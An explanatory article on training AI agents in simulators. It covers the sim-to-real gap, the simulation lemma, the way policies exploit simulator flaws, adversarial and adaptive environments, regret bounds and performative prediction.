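# Predictable and adversarial environments: when training an AI in simulation carries over to the real world

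## Training in simulation and the three ways a world can behave

Training in simulation means letting an AI system practise a task inside a computer program that imitates the place where the system will work. Developers of robots, driverless cars, game-playing programs and pricing systems use it. Practice in the program costs very little, so the system can practise for far longer than anyone could afford outside it. What it learns is useful only to the extent that the program behaves like the real place. Some places are easy to imitate well enough. Others contain people who watch what the system does and change their behaviour in response, and those responses are much harder to program in advance.

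### Learning from a score

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score rather than from worked examples. For example, a two-legged robot might have to cross a room. Many times a second, its sensors measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body. A rule called the *policy* turns these readings into commands to the motors. The policy is now usually a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. After the robot moves, new readings arrive along with a number called the *reward*, which might be one point for each centimetre gained and minus two hundred for a fall. The *environment* is everything that the policy acts on and gets readings and rewards from. This includes the floor and the furniture, and also the robot's own legs, since the policy can only send them commands and register what happens.

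At the start, the numbers in the network are random and the robot topples at once. The training procedure runs many attempts, compares their total rewards, and adjusts the numbers to make commands that led to more reward than usual more likely. Nobody supplies the right commands. The procedure compares totals because a lunge may earn forty points now but lose two hundred half a second later, when the robot hits the floor. Identifying which of several hundred earlier commands caused the fall takes a great many attempts, and putting a real robot through a million falls is not practical.

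A *simulator* is a program or learned model that stands in for the real environment during training or testing. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists cost, privacy and safety among the obstacles to collecting real data, and describes simulated data as cheaper and faster to produce. A thousand simulated robots running in parallel at ordinary speed gather about six weeks of practice in an hour, and no hardware is damaged when they fall. A simulator can also produce rare cases on demand. In one project that Liu and David describe, researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to generate labelled images of street objects that are scarce in real collections, such as fire hydrants, and the extra images improved the detection of objects in real scenes. In another project, a team trained policies for a robotic hand in a physics simulator and then ran them successfully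 on the physical hand.

Results do not always carry over so well, and the usual measure of the loss is the *sim-to-real gap*. For a policy π, let *S*(π) be its average score in simulation and *R*(π) its average score in the real environment, on the same measure. Then

gap(π) = *S*(π) − *R*(π).

A robot that crosses a room in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 60 of 100 real ones has a gap of 35 percentage points between simulation and reality. The gap depends on the policy as much as on the simulator. A policy that shuffles cautiously and succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts both in simulation and in reality has no gap, but it is worse than the first policy because it crosses the real room less often.

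Liu and David use the term "sim-to-real gap" slightly differently, to mean the mismatch between what a simulator produces and what people observe in the world. They attribute it largely to idealised assumptions, such as leaving out friction, air resistance, changes in lighting or sensor delay. It helps to separate this mismatch, which is *model error*, from the gap, which is the score a policy loses as a result. More practice in the same simulator does not reduce model error. A given model error may lower the score a lot or not at all, depending on whether the policy relies on the faulty part of the simulator.

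If a task involves other players, the simulator has to supply them too. *Self-play* does this by training an agent (a system that acts in an environment) in games against or alongside copies of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. In 2017 the company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and random moves, trained only by playing itself, and then won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

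### Ice, a junction and a spam filter

An environment is *indifferent* if it follows fixed laws whatever policy the agent uses. Ice is an example. It is hard to simulate because its grip varies with the temperature, the film of water on top and the sole of the foot, and a programmer may well get it wrong. But it does not become slipperier because a robot has learned to walk on it. An indifferent environment can still respond to an action, as when thin ice cracks under a heavy step. The ice cracks in the same way under any robot of that weight, so an engineer's measurements remain valid after the robot has improved.

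The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew much the same distinction in the 1950s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he contrasted the passive resistance of nature with the active resistance of an opponent. He wrote that a physicist can get away with bad days because nature will not find out the method of an experiment "and change her policy", whereas an alert opponent will punish a chess player for a single mistake. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Multiagent Framework* defines nature as a special agent with no preferences and no strategy, and counts any other agent that is not acting strategically as part of nature. A frozen chess program, which will always choose its moves by the same rule, is therefore part of nature for a learner who practises against it, however strong the program is.

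A *predictable-by-design* environment is one that people have arranged so that its behaviour is easy to foresee. A road junction with traffic lights is an example. Drivers have plans of their own, and hardly anyone could predict where they would go in an open field. At the junction, the lights, painted lanes and threat of a fine leave each driver very few options, and nearly all drivers take one of them. A documented software interface is also predictable by design, because its makers publish which requests it accepts and what it sends back. Unlike the predictability of ice, this kind has to be maintained. If the signals fail or drivers stop obeying them, traffic at the junction becomes hard to predict again, much as it would be in the field.

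Spam filters face people who study them. Suppose a filter has learned from last month's mail that messages containing the word "lottery" are nearly always junk. The senders notice that nobody is answering, so they try misspelling the word or putting the text inside a picture. They send samples to their own accounts to see what gets through and keep whatever works, so next month's mail is different because the filter worked. A simulator built from last month's mail contains last month's spammers, so a high score in it is a poor guide to how the filter will do on next month's mail.

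An environment is *responsive* if it contains people or systems that change their behaviour because of the agent's policy. It is also *adversarial* if some of those who respond gain when the agent fails, as spammers do when a spam filter misses their messages. Many responses are harmless or even helpful. For example, a shop may rewrite its newsletter because it keeps going to the junk folder, and both the shop and the reader benefit if the filter then sorts it correctly.

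Most real settings combine more than one kind of behaviour. A driverless car on a winter evening has to cope with black ice, traffic lights, and perhaps drivers who cut in ahead of it because they have noticed that it always brakes. Its developers may have good reason to trust their simulator about skids and traffic lights, but much less reason to trust it about those drivers. The labels are therefore more useful when applied to parts of a task than to driving as a whole. People's interests can also be mixed. Poole and Mackworth give the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean and inviting street but compete for the customers who walk down it.

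### Exact rules and other players

Simulators can work even when there is an opponent, as they do for chess but not for the spam filter. People often confuse whether an environment's rules can be written down exactly with whether anyone in it responds to the agent. These are separate properties, and all four combinations of them occur.

| | Nobody responds to the agent | Somebody responds to the agent |
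|---|---|---|
| **Exact rules** | Solving a Rubik's cube | Chess against a rival who studies the agent's games |
| **No exact rules** | Walking on ice | Trading in a crowded market |

Teaching materials on AI routinely separate the two. *Tasks & Agent Types* (Blair, 2018) has separate entries for "known" environments, whose rules or physics the agent has been given, and "single-agent" ones. Course slides from the University of Basel list whether the other agents are adversarial, cooperative or selfish separately from whether chance plays a part and how much the agent can observe.

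A chess program can simulate the rules of the game exactly, and it can practise against itself for only the cost of electricity. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that the celebrated game results had all come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A market can't be simulated this way. An exchange has rules about orders, but the price depends on what thousands of traders decide to do, and they decide partly by watching one another. *Multiagent Framework* makes a similar comparison between poker and bargaining in a marketplace or on the Internet. Some cards in poker are hidden, but the game is predictable in the sense that everyone knows the proportions of the deck. Bargaining has looser rules, and its participants have more complicated aims.

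Exact rules determine which moves are legal but not which legal move a rival will choose, so a policy that has only played against copies of itself may still meet play it has never practised against. Even so, the table helps explain why people go to the expense of building predictable environments. Traffic engineers cannot remove the other drivers, but they can make a junction predictable enough to move it up a row in the table, or most of the way.

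### Two meanings of "cooperative"

The word "cooperative" has two senses, and a situation can fit one without fitting the other. In the first, a road or a factory floor is cooperative when somebody has built it to behave predictably. The second comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, and concerns payoffs. Poole and Mackworth call agents fully cooperative when they share a utility function, meaning that they agree on how much each outcome is worth. The opposite extreme is the *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

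The drivers at the junction are cooperative only in the first sense, because each wants the green light and they share no significant payoff. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase do share a payoff, since either both get it to the bottom or neither does, but the one walking backwards may not know which way the other is about to turn. Partners with a common aim can therefore be hard to predict, and a simulator can get them wrong just as it can get rivals wrong. To avoid confusion, we can call the first sense a predictable-by-design environment and the second a *common-payoff game*, a game in which all players get the same reward.

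### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments, which David Epstein's book *Range* popularized, resembles the threefold division, but its categories don't match those three because it sorts environments by the feedback a learner gets. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a kind environment as one where people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgments. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in judgments that are quite wrong.

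The presence of an opponent does not determine whether a learning environment is kind or wicked. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells Hogarth's favourite example, a New York physician of the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The forecasts always came true because the physician was carrying the infection from one tongue to the next. This environment was wicked even though it contained no opponent. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes a checklist from Hogarth's 2001 book *Educating Intuition* in which the model of a kind learning structure is the professional tennis player, who faces an opponent in every match. The model of a wicked one is the emergency-room doctor, who rarely finds out what happened to the patients.

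Later writers have blurred this distinction. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, attributes to Hogarth a definition of kind environments by stable rules and repetitive patterns as well as clear feedback. On that reading, "kind" comes close to meaning "indifferent or predictable by design". Hogarth's own papers do not support this reading. Hogarth and colleagues say they have not explicitly considered environments that change over time, and think these are likely to be wicked at one level. But they add that such an environment can be kind if the learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons. Commoncog argues that kindness is a property of how a person learns, not of the field, since investors who keep a journal of their decisions make their own learning environment kinder without changing the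 market.

The 2015 paper distinguishes a learning setting, where people gather information, from a target setting, where they use it, and calls the environment kind when the two match except for random error. A simulator is a learning setting in this sense, and the real world is its target setting. One of the paper's examples is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with test scores above 10, and so never observes how the low scorers would have performed. Similarly, an AI trained in a simulator without rare events never observes those events. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is partly systematic.

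They nonetheless recommend the right sort of simulation. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a random process one at a time before answering probability questions that people typically get wrong. The participants' answers were quite accurate. Hogarth and Soyer had set up the process themselves, so they could make the practice match the questions. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker concludes from the 2015 paper that engineers should make their systems as kind as they can. Brooker calls security an inherently wicked part of the field, because attackers work hard to make it so.

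## How a simulator's errors turn into failures in the real world

In an indifferent environment, nobody responds to the agent, so a simulator can go wrong only by getting the fixed laws wrong. The damage from such mistakes has a mathematical limit, which depends on the simulator's prediction error at each step and, more heavily, on how many steps count towards the score.

### Markov decision processes

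Researchers state this limit for a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an environment with fixed laws. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, define one by its states, its actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, and the rewards. For example, a robot on ice might be upright, slipping or down. If it takes a long stride while upright, it might have a 95% chance of still being upright a moment later, a 4% chance of slipping and a 1% chance of being down. These chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot came to be upright or which policy chose the stride. An environment with people who adapt to the policy doesn't meet this condition, because the chances then depend on the policy too.

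The usual score adds up the rewards but gives later ones less weight. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by a *discount factor* g, a reward two steps ahead by g², and so on. If g is 0.99 and each step earns at most 1 point, the highest possible score is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Discounting at this rate has the same effect as a 1% chance that the task ends after each step, so the policy is in effect optimized for about the next 100 steps.

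A simulator is then a second Markov decision process, with the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different probabilities. As before, *S*(π) and *R*(π) are the policy's average scores in the simulator and the real world.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose the simulator gives the long stride a 1% chance of ending in a fall and a 99% chance of staying upright, when the real chances are 2% and 98%. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is 0.01, the amount of probability that would have to move from one outcome to the other to make them match. Let e be the largest such distance for any state and action.

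The *simulation lemma* turns this one-step error into a limit on the error in the whole score. Kearns and Singh proved the first version, in order to show that an agent could plan in a model it had pieced together from its own experience. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the form now in common use. In terms of total variation, it is

|*S*(π) − *R*(π)| ≤ g·e/(1 − g)².

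The formula comes from comparing two runs of the same policy, one in the simulator and one in the world, that start in the same state. Until they diverge, the runs can be matched so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e at each step. The chance that they have diverged by step t is therefore at most t·e. They earn the same rewards until they diverge, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 point a step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most t·e, weighted by gᵗ, and adding this up over all steps gives the formula. The term 1/(1 − g) is squared because a longer task gives the runs more chances to diverge and also leaves more steps to lose points on afterwards.

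With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound for a fixed policy is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9 points on a scale of 100. Training picks the policy that scores best in the simulator. That policy's simulated score may be up to 9.9 points too high, while the simulated score of the policy that is best in the real world may be up to 9.9 points too low. The chosen policy may therefore fall up to 19.8 points short of the best one in the real world. With e = 0.01, the bound for a fixed policy is 99 points, which guarantees almost nothing, and the doubled bound of 198 points exceeds the scale.

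Lobel and Parr noticed that t·e overstates the chance that the simulated and real runs have diverged by step t, since t·e eventually exceeds 1. The exact limit on that chance is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and using it gives a tighter bound.

| One-step error e | Fixed policy, usual bound | Fixed policy, sharper bound | Policy best in simulation, usual bound | Policy best in simulation, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
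| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 198 | 99.5 |

The sharper bound helps most when the simulator is poor, but even then a 1% error per step allows the chosen policy to lose nearly everything.

### Why the loss is often smaller

Lobel and Parr also showed that no better bound for a fixed policy is possible without further assumptions. Their worst case has only two states, which could represent a robot walking along a ledge and the same robot after it has fallen off. The robot earns 1 point per step on the ledge and nothing after falling, because it can never climb back. If the simulator leaves out a real 1-in-1,000 chance of falling at each step, the simulated score is 100 and the real score is 91.

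Most mistakes are less permanent than that. Suppose the robot is instead walking on level ground and takes as long as ten steps to get up after a fall. The simulator's error is the same size as before, but the real score is now about 99. The policy detects that the robot is down and sends the commands for getting up, so the two runs diverge and then come back together. The lemma does not account for this kind of feedback.

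The lemma also uses the worst error in any state, including states the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy meets in the simulator, so a bad model of deep snow doesn't count if the simulated robot stays on the path. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, writes the lemma as an exact equation in which an error in predicting the next state matters only as much as it changes the expected score from there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but still gives every policy the right score.

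*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores for a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the two scores were close. The paper says this is probably due to the short planning distance and constant replanning, and that models of other tasks may be less accurate. For robots more generally, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a simulator can't copy the real dynamics exactly and doesn't need to, because a policy can be robust to the differences.

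### How training exploits a simulator's flaws

Other losses are much larger than the simulator's average error. Imagine 1,000 candidate policies for crossing a room. The simulator scores 999 of them correctly, at 60 points or a little less. The last policy wedges the robot's foot into the floor in a way that the simulator's collision code handles wrongly, so the simulated robot shoots forward. This policy scores 95 in simulation and 5 in reality. The simulator's error averages less than a tenth of a point across all the policies, but training picks the policy with the highest simulated score, which is off by 90 points.

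This is *model exploitation*, and it requires no opponent. Training favours whatever raises the simulated score, whether that is real skill or a simulator error. Dann and colleagues tested how much this matters when the simulator is learned from data. For each of four standard control tasks, they used an ordinary method to collect a million steps of experience, fitted a simulator to the data, and trained a new policy entirely in that simulator. They then ran the policy on the original task, which was also a physics program, standing in for reality. The policies failed to achieve meaningful performance on three of the four tasks. When Dann and colleagues instead rewarded the data-gathering policy for reaching places where the simulator predicted badly, policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible score on all four.

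*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when policies can mix their actions in any proportions, a simulator ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks all policies exactly as the world does or gives them all the same score. So a simulator that gives equal scores to some unequal policies, but not to all policies, must also put a worse policy above a better one somewhere. The result holds even among policies that are all nearly the best. Such reversals can be tiny, but the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. With e = 0.001, it rules out reversals of more than 1 point for planning distances up to about 32 steps. With e = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps.

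*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit its simulator's errors in a computer game where two teams of five heroes fight over a map of towers. Kieto trained a neural network to imitate the game, trained a policy inside the imitation, and tested it in the actual game against an opponent whose policy never changed. In two training runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six more updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the imitation tracked the collapse. In the actual game, the heroes were killing less and dying less because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The imitation gave too much reward for gathering experience points in safety, and dying was penalized, so the policy could earn more reward in the imitation by staying out of fights.

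When Kieto tested the imitation on the recorded games used to build it, it predicted about the right number of tower falls. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. A model fitted to one set of situations can be badly wrong in the situations that a policy trained on it reaches. In response, Kieto kept retraining the imitation on the policy's newest real games and penalised the policy for straying far from the version that had done best in reality. The win rate rose from 33.7% to 70.2%, but only from one of the two starting sides. No player wins from the other side, including the fixed opponent when it plays itself. The process took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between versions of the policy.

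### Sampling error and model error

These cases make it possible to say what more practice can and cannot fix. Let π* be the best policy in the real world and π̂ the one that training delivers. The shortfall between them splits into three parts:

*R*(π*) − *R*(π̂) = [*R*(π*) − *S*(π*)] + [*S*(π*) − *S*(π̂)] + [*S*(π̂) − *R*(π̂)].

The middle part is at most the difference between π̂'s score in the simulator and the best score available there. It reflects *sampling error*, since training used only a finite number of runs and luck made some policies look better or worse than they were. The other two parts come from model error, and the last is the sim-to-real gap of the delivered policy.

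Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of practice. Suppose it accounts for 10 points after one day in a simulator with e = 0.001. It then falls to 1 point after 100 days and a tenth of a point after 10,000 days. The guaranteed maximum for the total shortfall falls from 29.8 to 20.8 and then to 19.9, but more practice in that simulator can't bring it below 19.8. Testing in the simulator has a similar limit, since a million runs would measure *S*(π) very precisely but leave *R*(π) as uncertain as before.

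Random noise in a simulator is mostly a sampling problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors in the simulated rewards average out to zero, a common training method still moves the policy in the right direction on average. The noise only makes individual steps more erratic, and more runs reduce this effect. An error that is always in the same direction, like the inflated experience points in Kieto's imitation, does not average out.

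When a simulator is learned from real data, more of that data can reduce model error too. Kearns and Singh calculate how many times an agent must try each action in a state before its estimated probabilities are close enough for planning. In their formula, halving the error takes about four times as many tries, and tries in the real world are expensive. Dann and colleagues separate out an error that remains even with unlimited data, because the kind of model chosen cannot represent the world exactly. For example, a simulator that treats every object as perfectly rigid cannot reproduce how a rubber foot bends, however many footsteps its developers record, unless they change the simulator itself.

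### Chaos and long horizons

Some physical systems can't be predicted far ahead, even with the correct laws. In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error in an object's position doubles every second, a millimetre becomes a metre in about ten seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to a micrometre, delays this by only another ten seconds. Aljalbout and colleagues give air turbulence as an example, and warn that a policy fitted too closely to particular simulated conditions may fail unpredictably when the starting state is slightly different. They add that simulators advance time in small steps, and rounding errors from each step can accumulate over a long task even without chaos.

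A learned simulator can drift in simpler ways. *Rollback* (2026) describes one that predicted the outcome of shots in a curling task. After the first stone stopped at the centre of the target, the simulator gradually moved it to the edge and left it there. The imagined shot therefore got the wrong score, which was then used to train the policy.

The simulation lemma can overstate small physical errors. A simulator that always places a foot a hundredth of a millimetre off never predicts the exact position, so its total variation error is 1, the worst possible, even though it may be excellent for training. Dann and colleagues therefore also use a measure of how far off each prediction is. Their bound then depends on how steeply the expected score changes with position. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre hardly matters on level ground, but it matters a great deal in a chaotic system if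 the policy has to choose its actions far in advance. A drone that corrects its tilt many times a second can fly in turbulence that nobody can forecast, because it doesn't have to predict where a gust will have carried it a minute later.

### The indoor training effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where making the training environment as much like the real one as possible gave worse results, contrary to what the discussion above suggests. They named the effect after tennis, where a beginner who trains on a calm indoor court may learn the strokes faster than one who trains outside in the wind, and then play better in the wind as well.

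Bono and colleagues built small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, in 60 variants. To make a noisy game, they added random numbers to the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, then rescaled the results so that they still summed to 1. They drew new random numbers before each game. A ghost in Pac-Man might then jump to a square it could not normally reach. They trained one group of agents in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, then tested both in the noisy one. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

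In several variants, agents trained in the noise-free game scored higher. This happened at both the low and the high noise level, with two learning methods and two ways of exploring. It also happened when the changes were more natural than random noise. According to MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025), one test used ghosts that moved normally but favoured up and down over left and right.

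Which group did better depended on what the agents had tried during training. The noise-free group tended to do as well or better when both groups had explored mostly the same combinations of state and action, but the group trained with noise tended to do better when their exploration differed a lot. Bono compares the second case to a player who has used only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside. The correlation between exploration and performance was moderate in Pac-Man (0.43 in absolute value) and weaker in Pong (0.26).

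The distinction between sampling error and model error probably explains this result. Training without the noise introduces some model error, but it also makes each game more informative, because chance obscures the results of an action less. When practice is limited, this benefit can outweigh the added model error. In a fixed Markov decision process, one of the two learning methods is certain to find the best policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, so training without the noise should lose its advantage with unlimited practice. However, the scores had levelled off by 1,000 games, so the advantage lasted beyond the first few games.

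The finding may not apply to robots, whose developers often do the reverse and vary their simulators at random, a method called *domain randomization*. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Atari games and mainly older learning methods that store a separate number for every state and action. A method based on neural networks did give consistent results in Pac-Man, using 50 agents and 10,000 games each. The noise in all these games came from fixed odds. Some ghosts were more likely to move towards Pac-Man than away, but none adapted to how an agent had learned to play.

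## What changes when the world responds to the learner

Suppose one intruder comes each night and uses one of two gates. A guard can watch only one gate, and catches any intruder who uses it. An engineer builds a simulator that draws each night's intruder from a log of past nights, in which 80% of intruders used gate A. In this simulator, the best policy is to watch gate A every night, which catches 80% of intruders.

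If the intruders notice, they all switch to gate B and the guard catches nobody, which is a sim-to-real gap of 80 percentage points. A guard who tosses a fair coin each evening catches half of them on average, whatever they do. No other policy guarantees as much, because if the guard favours one gate, the intruders can all use the other, which is watched less than half the time.

The simulator correctly scores the coin toss at 50%, but it scores a policy that is worthless against intruders who adapt 30 points higher. Neither more replay nor a longer log from the same period can reveal the problem, because every entry records where intruders went while the guard kept the old habits. In an indifferent environment, the largest one-step error e is a fixed property of the simulator, but here it depends on the guard's policy. It is zero while the guard keeps the old habits, and 0.8 once the guard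 always watches A and the intruders have moved.

### Markov games

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley described the general form of this problem in 1953, under the name *stochastic games*. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it to AI research in 1994. A *Markov game* has states, like a Markov decision process, but each player has a set of actions and a reward of its own, and the chance of reaching the next state depends on what all the players do. If the learner takes action a in state s, and the opponent's policy μ picks action o with probability μ(o | s), the learner faces the transition probabilities

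*P*(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · *P*(s′ | s, a, o).

While μ stays fixed, this is an ordinary Markov decision process and the simulation lemma applies. If the opponent changes μ because the learner has improved, the probabilities on the left change even though the rules of the game stay the same. Littman later noted in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the general model came first. Markov decision processes, the special case in which only the learner makes choices, date from 1957.

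Littman's 1994 experiment used a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained a policy for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, using Q-learning, a standard method that treats the opponent as part of the environment. The policy won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy lost all of their roughly 5,500 games. Another Q-learning policy, trained against a second learner, won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written program but also lost every game to a challenger trained to beat it.

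Q-learning looks for a policy that always makes the same move in the same position, but in this game a perfect defence exists against any attack that predictable. Littman's alternative evaluated each choice by the opponent's most damaging reply and could randomize its moves. Its two policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, below the 50% that a fully trained version should reach. Some researchers later objected to freezing the policies, since a learner that kept adapting could correct a habit once an opponent began to exploit it. Littman replied that it is still reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit.

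### Three kinds of regret

Now suppose the guard has no log and must learn on the job, over T nights. On some nights nobody comes, so a guard who sees nobody at one gate can't tell whether someone used the other. *Regret* is how many fewer intruders the guard catches than a comparison policy would have caught. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per night shrinks towards zero. How fast regret grows depends on how the intruders choose between the gates.

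| How the intruders choose | Regret grows like | Growth from 100 to 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds every night | log T | 2 times |
| A schedule written in advance | √T | 10 times |
| In response to the guard's recent choices | T^(2/3) | 22 times |
| In response to everything the guard has ever done | T | 100 times |

When the odds are fixed, the guard is compared with one who always watches the better gate. The guard soon has a good idea which gate that is and needs to check the other less and less often, so the guard's shortfall grows only logarithmically over time. This rate assumes that the odds never change, so it describes only the simplest kind of indifferent environment. The standard survey of this case and the next is *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

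In the second case, an adversary may write any schedule, but must finish it before the first night. The guard is compared with the single gate that would have caught the most intruders on that schedule. An algorithm called EXP3 picks a gate at random each night and shifts the odds towards gates where it has caught intruders. For two gates and 10,000 nights, its regret is at most about 311 catches, or three per hundred nights. But the best single gate can be a low standard. If the schedule alternates between A and B, either gate catches half the intruders, so a guard who also catches half has no regret despite missing an obvious pattern.

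EXP3 has the same guarantee against an adversary who responds to the learner, but *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the guarantee means much less there. Ordinary regret measures how a different choice would have done against the moves the adversary actually made, even though the adversary might have moved differently in response to that choice. A learner can even lower its regret by provoking the adversary into making every option equally bad. The paper therefore uses *policy regret*, which compares the learner with what a fixed choice would have earned if the adversary had been responding to that choice all along.

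No learner can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, suppose the learner opens with a particular move with probability p > 0. The adversary takes 1 point in every later round if the learner opened with that move, whatever it does afterwards, and takes nothing otherwise. The learner loses about pT points on average, while a learner who had always made a different move would have lost none. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because in any given round every move loses the same number of points.

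This adversary remembers every past choice and can punish the learner for it indefinitely, which is a strong assumption for most opponents. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of rounds, a learner can repeat each choice long enough for the adversary to forget its earlier behaviour before judging the result. This gives the T^(2/3) in the table. Comparing the learner with fixed choices is also too weak a test for the guard's problem. Against fully adaptive intruders, a guard who always watches the same gate catches nobody, so a guard who tosses a coin easily does better. A useful comparison there has to include choosing gates at random with fixed odds, as well as always choosing the same gate.

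*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games and finds that learning can remain impractical even when the opponent has a short memory. Even if the opponent also follows a fixed rule, it may respond to each of the learner's policies in an unrelated way, so the learner can't use the response to one policy to predict the response to another. A game with ten states, ten moves and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies to try. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, regret returns to the order of √T. By this account, a responsive environment can be learnable when its responses are regular enough, though the learner still has to provoke those responses to observe them.

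### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can cause the same trouble even without an opponent. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with settings θ is in use. The bank wants a low error on D(θ), but it can train only on data that appeared under an earlier model.

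The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data. Suppose the guard does this monthly, watching whichever gate most intruders used the month before. The first log shows 80% of intruders at A, so the guard watches A and everyone uses B. The next model predicts that every intruder will use B, so the guard moves there and everyone uses A. The guard never catches anyone, although every simulator after the first predicts a 100% catch rate. Perdomo and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

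They also prove when retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data shift for a given change in the model. Let β measure how sharply the slope of the error changes when the data or the model's settings change, and γ how strongly the error curves upward around its minimum. If

ρ = ε·β/γ < 1,

each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a single resting point by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. With ρ of 1 or more, retraining can cycle for ever. In a simulation based on real credit records, where applicants could alter three of ten recorded facts about themselves, retraining converged within a few rounds when altering them was costly and failed to converge when it was cheap. Small, gradual updates sometimes converged outside the range that the theory guarantees.

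A model at the resting point is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model. It need not be the best model to deploy. In an example adapted from the paper, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when the forecast is f. A forecast of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though heads comes up only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

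The condition ρ < 1 rules out many real cases, because people often act on a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome a lot. They prove that the learner can still reach stability, however people respond. The learner has to use a method whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than T, keep all the models it produces, and pick one at random for each use. For many kinds of model, one such method is to retrain on the whole history instead of the latest month.

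A guard who forecasts from the whole history would settle on a forecast near 50% for each gate. That forecast is accurate, but a guard who always goes to the gate with the slightly higher number still catches nobody if the intruders can work out which gate that is. Stability can even be harmful, since Farina and Perdomo cite cases where the stable model has the highest error of all. Reaching stability also takes real deployments. Their general guarantee improves with the square root of the number of models deployed, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce the number of deployments needed.

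Economists encountered this problem much earlier. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments cannot predict the effect of a new policy from patterns in data gathered under an old one, and Ragnar Frisch had made a similar argument in 1938. In past data, for example, high inflation might go with low unemployment. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the pattern disappears. A common illustration of this *Lucas critique* is that nobody has ever robbed the gold depository at Fort Knox, but thieves might try if the guards were dismissed.

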